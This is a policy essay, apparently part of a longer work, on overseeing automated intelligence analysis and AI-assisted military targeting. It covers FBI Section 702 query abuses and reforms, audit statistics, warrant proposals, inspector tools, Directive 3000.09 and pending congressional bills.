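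One of the best-documented cases of American staff misusing intercepted data did not depend on advanced software. FBI employees improperly searched the Section 702 database more than 278,000 times, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023), though Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* says "up to" that number. They looked up crime victims, people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, as McBrien (2023) reported when the surveillance court unsealed its opinion. Having people run the searches did not prevent the abuse.

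Simple features of the FBI's software added to the number of improper searches. The fullest public account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). A batch tool let an employee search for many people under one justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. Until mid-2021, FBI systems also included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, because the designers did not want staff to miss a threat. Some employees therefore searched Americans' messages without knowing it, which makes it hard to blame them for the intrusion they caused.

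The FBI was slower than the CIA and the NSA to make its staff write down why they were searching for an American. The surveillance court criticised the FBI for this in 2018, and the FBI then let staff pick a reason from a drop-down menu. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI made staff write their own explanations.

The FBI blamed the improper searches on a misunderstanding between its employees and Justice Department lawyers about the rules. In *Review and Reform*, testimony to a Senate committee in favour of renewing the law, Klein (2026) says there has not been one documented case of intentional abuse of Section 702. Goitein (2026), in a statement to the same hearing also titled *Review and Reform*, describes repeated and sometimes systemic violations. Both can be right, because an analyst may break a rule by honestly misreading it.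 But the court had identified the confusion in 2018, and by 2021 the people most at fault were those who had still not cleared it up.

The analysts seem to have faced little punishment. According to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams, a senior FBI official said analysts in some of the cases had to take extra training. In 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for repeated negligence and began referring reckless or deliberate misuse to its Inspection Division.

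But the searches left records, and the records let other people act. Justice Department lawyers audited them and reported violations to the court, which had the power to reject the FBI's procedures and kept pressing for changes. In the summer of 2021 the FBI stopped including Section 702 data by default, and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. Reported searches for Americans then fell sharply:

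| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The last figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Measuring from the 2021 peak exaggerates the improvement, because one investigation of foreign hackers accounts for most of that year's rise, but the 2022 total was still 86% below 2020's. These counts include all searches, not only improper ones. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that most of the violations auditors identified in the year after April 2024 were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

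The FBI's filtering tool left no search history for Justice Department lawyers to audit, so they could only estimate that "most, but not necessarily all" of the searches would have met the standard. Goitein finds it highly implausible that the new legal requirements alone cut searches by more than 90% in 2024, and thinks these uncounted searches could explain part of the drop. According to the Brennan Center, the FBI later used another such tool, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing", which would mean that the department responsible for catching violations had approved the method.

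Outsiders cannot yet judge who is accountable when software did the analysis. The Western Journal, citing The New York Times, reports that the Justice Department is appealing the court's March 2026 ruling on these tools. The privacy group EPIC sued on 24 November to obtain the secret opinion.

Holding individuals to account may also discourage legitimate searches. Several FBI employees told the inspector general that colleagues spoke of "FISA jail" and were wary of searching at all, though none admitted to such reluctance themselves. Klein recalls that before an army officer, Nidal Hasan, attacked the Fort Hood base in 2009, investigators failed to search a database that held his emails to a terrorist cleric. An audit of search records would miss that kind of error because the records list only the searches people ran.

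The FBI's records became useful because they eventually tied each search for an American to an employee and a reason. Software could keep better records than the FBI did, but a program that scores two million people every night may leave one log entry, with no reason for singling out anybody. Software may also supply the reasons. The FBI's internal auditors have developed a tool that rates how risky a proposed search is, and its developers are exploring machine learning to help staff write justifications that comply with the rules. An auditor who reads such a justification may learn only that the software can produce compliant wording, not whether the employee had grounds for the search.

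### Staff who refuse or disclose

Audits reveal only what auditors have access to and look for. Staff sometimes object to work that their superiors have approved. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many classified documents. Masnick and Cushing recall in *backdoor searches* that Section 702 was one of the programmes he exposed. He also revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme in 2015, and in 2020 a federal appeals court found that it had been unlawful.

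In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 published a letter to the prime minister and military leaders, refusing to take part in actions against Palestinians. They wrote that the unit gathered intimate information about people who had nothing to do with violence, and that Israel used this information to pressure some of them into becoming informers. The military doubted the claims and objected that the signatories had gone to the press before complaining to their commanders. It later dismissed them from reserve duty.

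Neither case proves that refusal or disclosure is always good. Snowden decided alone what to take, and a US House committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents had nothing to do with individual privacy. He has lived in Russia since 2013 and still faces espionage charges. But his disclosures helped end an unlawful programme that the surveillance court had repeatedly approved in secret.

Objections become less likely when fewer people see the work. Suppose each person on a programme has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting publicly. The chance that at least one person objects is then about 86% with 2,000 staff and about 2% with 20. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but 2,000 and 20 are roughly the sizes of the targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and of the Maven cell in the US Army's exercises. An agency sees part of this drop as a gain, since a smaller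 staff also leaks fewer secrets that deserve protection.

Inspectors can replace some of what is lost if they can choose their own files and report to someone outside the agency. But they see only a sample, often months later, and they depend on somebody giving them access. A company that supplies the software can refuse to sell it for certain uses, but may not know how a customer uses it, as Anthropic's chief executive found when asked about Claude and Minab. Developers could also train a model to refuse improper requests. That might stop a careless analyst, but an agency that controls the model can retrain it or switch to another.

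Engineers are the people most likely to remain. Snowden held technical posts, which gave him access to far more than most analysts see. An engineer who maintains the ranking program could still reveal how it works and what its operators have set it to find. The Unit 8200 signatories objected because they knew what their unit did with the private lives of the people it listened to, but the engineer may never read a message from the woman in Detroit or learn that the software chose her.

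## Proposals for intelligence agencies

Reforms could protect the woman in Detroit at several stages. A stricter search rule might keep the analyst out of her messages, a better check might establish that she was only helping to order flour, and an inspector might ask why the agency looked at her. After its improper searches, the FBI adopted some of the measures reformers want, so there is some evidence about how they work.

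### Letting only people start a search

*Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), a case for changing Section 702 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a model could continuously scan the database for certain sentiments or attributes and flag people to law enforcement. The most direct way to prevent this is to let only people start searches and require them to record their reasons. American analysts already have to do this for queries. That requirement doesn't cover the nightly scoring of two million people, because the NSA appears free to count it as processing rather than a query, so a new rule would also have to cover software that ranks people.

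An agency would then lose alerts about people nobody had thought to look for, and those alerts may be the main reason it bought the software. It could also comply without changing much, because an analyst might start a search for a good reason and leave it running for three years. Congress could make every search lapse after 30 days unless the analyst writes a new reason. But 50 analysts running 20 searches each would have to write 1,000 new reasons a month, and many would paste in the old ones.

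The full version of Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* recommends prohibiting some uses of AI, especially automated decisions. A ban depends less on analysts' diligence than human review does, but someone must still determine whether an automated ranking of people counts as a decision.

### A warrant before reading

*The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026), published two days before Section 702 lapsed, sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, that Congress should require a warrant or let the law expire. On 12 November the foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a court order before agencies search Americans' private communications, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also want to stop agencies from buying personal data that would otherwise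 require an order. Some members of Congress hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The groups oppose this because it would avoid a proper debate. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill, contains a narrower warrant requirement. As Americans for Responsible Innovation describes it, an agency could check whether an American appears in the database and would need a warrant only to read the contents. This answers one of the agencies' main objections, that they often run such checks before they have enough evidence to get a warrant.

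The warrant would come at the right moment for the sister, because the analyst would see her name in seventh place and have to persuade a judge before opening her messages. The judge might well find that a place on a ranked list was not enough. But the protection depends on how the law defines reading. If a model reads the messages and tells the analyst that she offered to call a supplier, he has learned their contents without opening them. The law would have to cover summaries, scores and answers that draw on the contents, or it would have the same gap as the present rule about typing an American's name.

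Opponents say that warrants would slow urgent investigations. The bill allows a search without a warrant when there is an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm, but the officer must justify it to the surveillance court and to Congress within 14 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says there is little evidence of harmful delay. It cites a 2025 ruling in the *Hasbajrami* case, in which a trial judge held that searching for an American requires a warrant and found that the government had not explained how getting one would have impeded its investigation. However, the searches in that case took place over several months, so it provides little evidence about how often agencies face urgent investigations.

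Searches for victims are harder to fit into the bill than emergency searches. In 2021 the FBI searched for Americans whom Russian hackers might have attacked. Nobody suspected these people of anything, so a judge might have had no grounds for a warrant. The emergency exception might not have applied either, because an attack on a company's network may not threaten anyone's life. Congress could let the FBI ask victims for their consent, or widen the exception to cover attacks on computer systems.

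The court would also need time to read the applications. In 2025 the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used about 15,000 search terms about Americans. If, as a hypothetical, analysts wanted to read the results of one in five, the court would receive about 3,000 applications a year, or 12 every working day. Without more judges, it might approve them as quickly as the officer approves his forty names.

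None of this would help the man with the bakery, who is not American but is the person the agency might put under surveillance or nominate as a target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that the proposed warrant protects only Americans.

### What the FBI's new rules achieved

The best evidence on written reasons and approvals comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog with access to classified files. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which its staff published in April, describes a series of changes at the FBI:

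| Change | Since | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user adds it | 2021 | Searches for Americans fell 93% between the two halves of the year, mostly because one user's huge batches ended |
| Political, media and religious figures need special approval | 2022 | Few violations; searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025 |
| A lawyer approves every batch of searches | September 2023 | A few improper searches, against tens of thousands from 2019 to 2021 |
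| Staff write the reason before searching, not afterwards | September 2023 | No separate figure |
| A supervisor or lawyer approves each search for an American, and the Justice Department audits it | April 2024 | 98.66% complied with the rules in the first year |

The batch rule has the clearest result. It brought a lawyer into decisions that could each produce thousands of improper searches, and the problem almost disappeared. The other measures overlap too much to tell which of them worked. Three people now review each search for an American, one beforehand and two afterwards, and the board's staff think this probably caused the improvement.

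The compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as being about Americans, so it excludes those made with the filtering tool. PCLOB staff consider the tool's privacy risks minimal because its results mostly overlapped with those of the employee's earlier, broader search. That is not very reassuring, since an employee would find a particular American's messages by narrowing a large set of results. The staff assessed the procedures that the surveillance court approved in 2025, so their conclusions don't account for the court's secret ruling of March 2026.

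The rules also had drawbacks. The Justice Department suggested that the long form, the wait for a lawyer, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline might be discouraging searches. It had also heard that some employees were reading through the data by hand instead of searching it. If that is common, rules meant to protect Americans are causing the FBI to read more of their messages. Neither the FBI nor the department has systematically studied why searches declined, so nobody knows how many worthwhile searches were not run.

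### Labels and links to sources

Written reasons come before the analysis, so they can't be used to catch errors in it. One proposal for catching errors is to label the software-written passages in an intelligence report. A minister would learn more from these labels than from a general phrase like "AI-enriched intelligence". But if the CIA's AI "coworkers" draft most key judgements, most passages will soon carry the label and readers will stop noticing it.

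Labels on automated analysis would be more useful if they described what people did to check it. A minister who reads "A linguist listened to this recording" knows that somebody had a chance to catch a transcription error, such as "crates" for "sacks". A minister who reads "An analyst read the 30 cited messages but not the other 370" knows where the errors are likely to be. The software already records which files the analyst opened, so most of these labels would take little work to produce. Agencies may still dislike them, because some would show that nobody checked the analysis.

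Linking each sentence in a summary to its source is a stronger measure. *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes software that records each item's source, and with it a reviewer could go from a sentence in the summary to the recording behind it. However, an agency that restricts who may hear a recording, in order to protect its source, will not want to give every reader a link to it. Reviewers would need wider access than readers, and each additional person with access could leak the material.

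Agencies must delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, which can remove evidence that an inspector would need. The analyst has reviewed the 30 messages that the summary cites, so the agency may keep them. It may have to delete the message in which the man complains to his sister about the price of flour, because no one opened it. An inspector who looked at the case in the sixth year could then open every message the summary cites, but not the one that suggests the man is innocent. An agency could prevent this by preserving everything the software read whenever a summary supports a warrant or a target nomination, though it would then keep the sister's private messages for longer.

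### Known cases and random samples

Agencies can also test software on old cases whose outcomes they know, but an archive of solved cases mostly contains guilty people. If a test uses 90 smugglers and 10 people whom investigators had cleared, a program that labels everyone a smuggler scores 90%. The agency needs many more cleared people, especially those who looked suspicious. They can be hard to find, because an agency seldom has a reason to finish investigating someone after losing interest in them. It should also avoid famous cases, because a language model's training data may include their outcomes.

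To test the software on current work, staff who didn't use it would take a random sample of its findings and redo the analysis from the original material. They should also take a random sample of what the software rejected, since nobody else will look at it. Reading 300 rejected messages takes ten hours at two minutes each. If none of them matters, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the rejected messages do. A sample this size would reveal a system that was failing badly, but 1% of a million rejected messages is still 10,000.

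If an agency samples searches from only a few offices, the result can depend on who works there. Before 2024, Justice Department lawyers audited 20 or 30 FBI field offices at a time. In the six months to May 2024, they found that 5.29% of searches broke the rules. Without the searches of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, the figure would have been 1.61%. A sample from the whole agency would give a fairer estimate, but office audits are better for finding analysts who have misunderstood the rules and correcting their mistakes.

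### Inspectors with access to the logs

The people who run these checks inside an agency still work for it. In *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface, Vieth-Ditlmann and Thorsten Wetzling (2019) proposed giving outside inspectors direct access to the agencies' operational systems. Inspectors could then make unannounced checks and run partly automated audits, without waiting for the agency to choose and print the files.

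The brief describes seven tools. One would test the filters that are supposed to remove legally protected people's data. Outsiders rarely check these filters. A deletion monitor would find data that an agency had kept too long, as can happen when it merges databases with different time limits. Another tool would trace a warrant from its approval to the data collected under it and each use of that data. Inspectors would get a detector for suspicious search patterns, a method for deciding where to spend their limited time, and alerts when an agency shared data with a foreign service. The last tool is regular talks with the telecoms companies that carry the intercepted traffic. Some oversight bodies already used some of these tools in 2019, while others came from financial supervision and computer security.

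Direct access to the logs would help the sister only if they recorded her, and a nightly scoring run or a tool like the FBI's filter may not leave such a record. Inspectors therefore also need a list of every tool that processes the data, and the right to object before an agency switches on a tool that keeps no record.

### When software inspects software

A program that flags suspicious searches could have the same weaknesses as one that flags suspicious people. It might learn from past violations and miss new kinds. If it came from the same supplier as the analysts' software, or used the same model, the same flaw could cause errors in both. An inspector might also come to trust it and approve any search it didn't flag.

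These risks are much smaller for some of Vieth-Ditlmann's tools than for others. A deletion monitor compares the date on a file with the date in the rules. A program that tracks authorisations checks for a valid warrant number. Neither tool has to interpret messages, and an inspector can confirm any result in a minute or two. Both rely on the agency's own records, so someone has to check occasionally that those records are accurate.

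The detector for suspicious searches is closer to the ranking program. Suppose analysts run 7,400 searches and 100 of them are improper, which is roughly the FBI's recent rate. A detector that catches 80% of the improper searches and wrongly flags 5% of the proper ones would give an inspector 445 searches to read, including 80 improper ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about six improper searches. The detector is therefore very useful, even though most of its alarms are false. An analyst who is wrongly flagged has to explain a search, but does not lose their privacy or their life.

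If the inspector reads only what the detector flags, the official count will be 80, and nobody will know about the 20 improper searches the detector missed. Reading 300 of the unflagged searches as well would give a 59% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Vieth-Ditlmann advises oversight bodies to add these tools to traditional inspection rather than replace it, and this arithmetic supports that advice. Inspectors would lose the benefit if a government bought the detector and then cut their numbers.

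For now, the Justice Department can have a person audit all of the FBI's recorded searches for Americans because there are only a few thousand a year. It could not do so if every automated scoring of a person counted as a search. With two million scores a night, inspectors would need software to audit them, and people would have to concentrate on the program's scoring criteria and the names it sends to analysts.

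### How much the overseers can do

The American board that reported on the FBI's reforms has one member left out of five. In early 2025 President Trump pushed out its three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum of three, but its staff could continue work already approved. That included the Section 702 project, which the board had approved in December 2024. The board would need a quorum again to open any investigation of AI tools that it had not already approved.

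Williams has defended the arrangement, saying an October 2024 policy lets the staff publish as long as one member remains. Critics dispute that the result is independent. "This is not a real PCLOB report, it's a BethCLOB report," Jake Laperruque told Nextgov (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The report's figures come largely from Justice Department and FBI records, which would be the same under a full board. But a full board might have interpreted them differently, and members who disagreed could have published their objections.

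Two of the dismissed members sued. A trial judge ruled their removal unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended the ruling that July. The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies too.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has much stronger powers. Judges in the commissioner's office must approve the most intrusive warrants, and its inspectors examine how agencies use them. The office therefore reviews surveillance that its own judges allowed, which makes review less separate from approval but means the office knows the cases. In 2025 the commissioner, Brian Leveson, said that the office faced "new and growing challenges" and that AI was transforming public authorities, according to Computer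 Weekly. A judge who approves a warrant for bulk interception sees the purposes for which the agency will select messages, but may not see the program that selects them.

The law also has gaps that more inspectors cannot fill. Privacy International found in November 2026 that British intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data-protection, human-rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act has not kept up with AI. Some reforms have loosened safeguards. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, endorsed lighter rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament adopted a version of them in 2024. These rules make it easier for agencies to use published information, but software can infer private facts from many public ones.

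New Zealand's inspector-general has examined the agencies' AI directly. The office planned the review in its 2023–24 work programme and began with a background paper, IGIS's *Global AI frameworks and regulation*. Horsley published the findings on the agencies in 2026. A small office can evidently do such reviews, but the agencies may change their software several times between them.

### Human review as an exemption

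Some agencies use a human checkpoint as a reason to avoid other safeguards. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess the effects of these systems on privacy and civil rights, train the staff who use them, and let people appeal decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

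*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticises the Department of Homeland Security for exploiting that phrase. The policy presumes several of the department's listed AI systems to be high-impact, but the department says they are not, because staff do not rely fully on their output. One is a border surveillance tower that detects objects, identifies those likely to be people and alerts agents. The department says the tower "merely alerts" agents. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the tower determines where armed officers go.

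The department has a point about errors, because an agent can look at the picture and see whether the tower has mistaken a cow for a person. That is much easier than checking a summary of 400 messages. Froude goes too far in suggesting that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, since reviewers in some experiments have improved on a machine's answers. But the policy separately requires an assessment of the tower's effect on people who live near the border and a way to appeal, and an agent checking the picture provides neither.

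The exemption also gives agencies a reason to keep a weak human check. An agency that can avoid an impact assessment by having someone click "approve" saves the most work by making that click as quick as possible. The budget office could remove this incentive by defining high-impact AI according to what happens to people afterwards. The tower would then count as high-impact because it directs armed officers to a particular person, even if an agent had carefully checked the picture first.

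## Rules and proposals for armed forces

The White House budget office's rules on high-impact AI do not cover national security systems, so they do not protect the people on the list of forty names. An older rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, does apply. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, however they found it, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Two neighbouring articles require attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure, and to presume, if in doubt, that a school, a house or a place of worship is not in military use.

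The word "feasible" is open to interpretation. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the word means whatever is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon has instructed commanders, in its law-of-war manual, to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

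These duties still apply when armed forces use new software, because they concern the target, whatever tool is used. But a presumption about doubtful cases helps only if someone has a doubt. An officer who read in the database only that the school in Minab belonged to a naval base would have had no doubt, so the presumption would not have protected the pupils. The officer would still have had to verify the target, but the treaty does not specify whether rereading the entry would have been enough.

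### A directive about weapons

The Pentagon's rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised publicly in January 2023. The weapons it covers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is a weaker requirement than having a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias appear above, ran the Pentagon office that handled the revision. He told reporters at the time, according to Breaking Defense, that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It mainly adds a review by senior officials before the Pentagon develops certain autonomous weapons, and another before it fields them. Some leaders in the department had seen the old version as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, as Lawfare recounts, and the revision was largely an attempt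 to clear up this confusion.

The directive classifies a weapon by what its operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it normally does not require the senior review.

If software condenses the 400 messages and nominates the man with the bakery, and an officer approves the nomination with one click, the guided missile that kills him is semi-autonomous. The definition requires only that a person selected the target, regardless of how the officer chose him. The directive mentions software that points out possible targets to an operator only as a feature that a semi-autonomous weapon may have. If an armed force does that work in a separate program such as Maven, most of the analysis behind a target nomination falls outside the directive. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need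 an Overhaul* for updating the definitions and keeping the basic scheme. That would be enough only if the update also covered software that isn't a weapon.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain that a rule for autonomous weapons misses some uses of AI in targeting. Autonomous weapons operate only while a force is carrying out a mission, but decision-support systems can also contribute earlier, for instance when staff draw up the list of targets. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to a death only if a person acts on it.

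The second route is safer if the person checks. But a mistake made while developing a target list can stay on the list for months, and everyone who later handles the list may assume somebody else has verified it. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in use. If an officer approves every nomination within seconds, the indirect route takes little longer than the direct one.

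Blanchard and Bruun of SIPRI say governments could add decision support to the existing international talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. They think the evidence could justify any of these and that the choice will depend on political will. But they recommend that states consider a dedicated process, and that any new effort use lessons from the weapons talks about how people work with machines. A single armed force has an easier choice, because it can extend its own directive without waiting for a treaty.

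### The rewrite ordered in June

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September. There seems to be no public report of a new version, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

The memorandum gives little indication of what the new directive will require of people. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in it, and "human oversight" appears only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". An armed force might satisfy that requirement by reviewing its strikes afterwards and correcting the next target list. This would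 be useful oversight, but nobody would have to examine a target before a strike. Small Wars Journal (2026) expected that the update might relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems.

The same memorandum cancelled a Biden-era one and its guidance. That guidance, from October 2024, contained some of the few American rules aimed directly at analysis. It required agencies to warn readers when an intelligence report was based solely on AI output. It also barred them from relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Trump ordered a replacement policy for national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, so the government may have new rules on automated analysis that the public cannot read.

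### What Congress has proposed

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) compares half a dozen bills on military AI that senators introduced in May and June. Few such bills pass on their own. Those that become law are usually included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year.

That bill is nearly finished. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on the version it reported in June and the one the House passed on 22 July. The committee's announcement does not mention AI. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) said that the House and Senate each released a version that day and had not resolved all their differences. The provisions below come from the summer texts, and the final law may weaken or omit them.

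The Senate committee took most of its AI text from a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added large parts of another by Mark Kelly. Kelly wanted people to retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In the committee's version, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". They must be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force, keep that use of force within the law, and understand the context in which the system operates.

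In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) sees the rules as an attempt to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive never clearly did. Systems would need a manual fail-safe and would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would sort them into two tiers of risk, with a required level of human judgment for each, and train staff to question and override their output. The rules would also forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and, unlike an earlier bill by Elissa Slotkin, provide no waiver. However, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

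The definition of ultimate human responsibility suits a drone better than Maven. An operator can terminate a drone's use of force, but Maven does not use force, and an officer who is able to abort a missile strike could still be aiming at the wrong building. The record-keeping rule would be more useful for overseeing analysis, because an investigator could find out why the software ranked one building above another. Just Security observes that the Senate bills focus on the decision to attack, and that AI used earlier, to develop and nominate targets, may not trigger objections.

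The committee's text would also create an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be the most useful entries. An officer who removes the man with the bakery from a target list has caught an error before it killed anyone, and counting such cases would help the armed force learn the system's error rate. But a repository contains only what somebody recognises as an incident. If Maven ranked the school in Minab highly because of an old database entry, a technician might see nothing to report. The repository should therefore include every wrong target, whatever the cause. According to Just Security, few of the Senate bills specifically require reports of harm to civilians or of staff relying too much on the software.

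The committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to establish that these systems work in realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House text is shorter and more relevant to automated analysis. Section 1524, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. That plainly includes Maven's ranked lists, so the directive would cover the analysis that informs a strike as well as the weapon. The new policy would have to cover human responsibility, testing, training, intervention and the tracing of decisions.

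The word "intended" may exclude relevant tools. A commander's chatbot that the Pentagon bought for office work is not intended to influence a strike, but its summary of a village can still end up in a target file. The phrase is also broad enough to include a program that calculates fuel, so the Pentagon would need the categories that the section calls for. The Pentagon would write those categories itself because the House text, as Liang notes, defers to it more than the Senate's does. A department that wanted to keep the analysis outside its rules could put most of it in the lightest category.

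### A second source for five years

The most specific proposal about checking is the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Jacobs, and a Republican, Tom Barrett, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 17 July. It was still a proposal in early December.

The bill would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. Any decision to use such a system for an intentionally lethal purpose would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" weakens this requirement considerably, because oversight alone would be enough, and a general who supervises a programme from a distance could be said to provide it. The requirement also applies to the decision to use the system, which need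 not concern a particular person or building.

A stricter requirement would apply for five years after the bill became law. A commander or operator would have to verify every target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes this as a non-AI source, but the bill's text would also allow a source partly generated by AI. A lawyer could even argue that the condition applies only to "data", which would allow any secondary source.

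The school in Minab is a good test, because people have since established what public information about it existed:

| Second source for the building | Exclusively generated by AI? | Could it reveal the school? |
|---|---|---|
| The old database entry | No | No |
| A new report by an analyst who relied on that entry | No | No |
| A model's label on a recent satellite photograph | Probably | Yes, if the model gets it right |
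| The same photograph, examined by an analyst | No | Yes |
| The school's website, found and translated by software | No | Yes |

The bill would accept the two useless sources and probably reject one that might have saved the children. Knowing whether AI generated a source does little to show whether that source can expose an error. People made the database entry, and it was wrong. Software may have translated the website, but its photographs of pupils did not depend on the database.

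A better test is whether the second source could be wrong for the same reason as the first. AI could still process the second source, as long as a person then examined the original, for example by opening the photograph or playing the recording. For the man with the bakery, an informant who knows what he sells would pass this test, but a second summary of the same phone's messages would not, whoever wrote it. If the agency had no such informant, it would have to find other evidence or leave him off the list. Such a rule would be hard on forces that attack individuals, but without it they could kill people based on evidence from a single phone.

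The duty also applies only if the use of force involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system, and the bill does not define "AI-enabled system". Maven may never have handled the school, in which case the duty might not have applied to the strike. Staff could also escape the duty by going back to an older method of choosing targets, even a less accurate one. Congress could avoid these problems by requiring a second source for every planned strike. That requirement would set a minimum standard for meeting the duty to verify targets, which the United States already accepts.

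The bill would exempt missile defence, where information from a second source would often arrive too late to stop the missile. It would also require the Pentagon to report within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, but not on how many wrong targets second sources had exposed. Congress would therefore see the rule's drawbacks but not its benefits, which is a bad basis for deciding whether to keep it when the five years run out.

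### Requirements in the purchase contract

As the customer, an armed force can demand better software without an act of Congress. It can specify in the contract what the screen shows and what the system records, before the supplier builds anything and before anyone is under time pressure.

Buyers could reasonably write fixes for several of the weaknesses described above into their contracts. They could require the software to display the age of every database entry, to block any nomination based on an expired entry until a second person had looked at it, and to make rejecting a target as quick as approving one. The system could also log which evidence the officer opened and which model contributed to the nomination, so that investigators could check whether Claude, for example, was involved. A commander could still ignore a warning, as some reportedly did before Minab, but overriding a block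 under his own name would leave a record that investigators could find quickly.

Contracts can also set the conditions for testing. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. Testing only in good weather would have missed that drop. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence, which is the right condition for a system that must distinguish a barracks from a school.

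The White House wants agencies to update their buying procedures within 120 days so that they can quickly adopt the newest models from several suppliers. It also asks for standard testing methods, but each new model may make different mistakes, so a test of an earlier model reveals little about its replacement. If the Pentagon replaces models every few months, it will have to repeat the tests as often or rely on results for models it no longer uses.

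### Sending doubtful cases to people

No armed force can examine every output of its software, so it has to decide which ones people should review. A design from West Point lets software carry out a chain of steps and refers low-confidence steps to a person. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would similarly require uncertain or anomalous outputs to go to a human for further review.

Staff can see more of the software's errors if they examine the nominations with the lowest confidence scores instead of a random sample. Suppose the software produces 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and the staff have time to examine 200. A random 200 would include about 20 of the errors. If the confidence scores are a good guide to which nominations are wrong, the 200 with the lowest scores might include 60 errors, three times as many for the same work.

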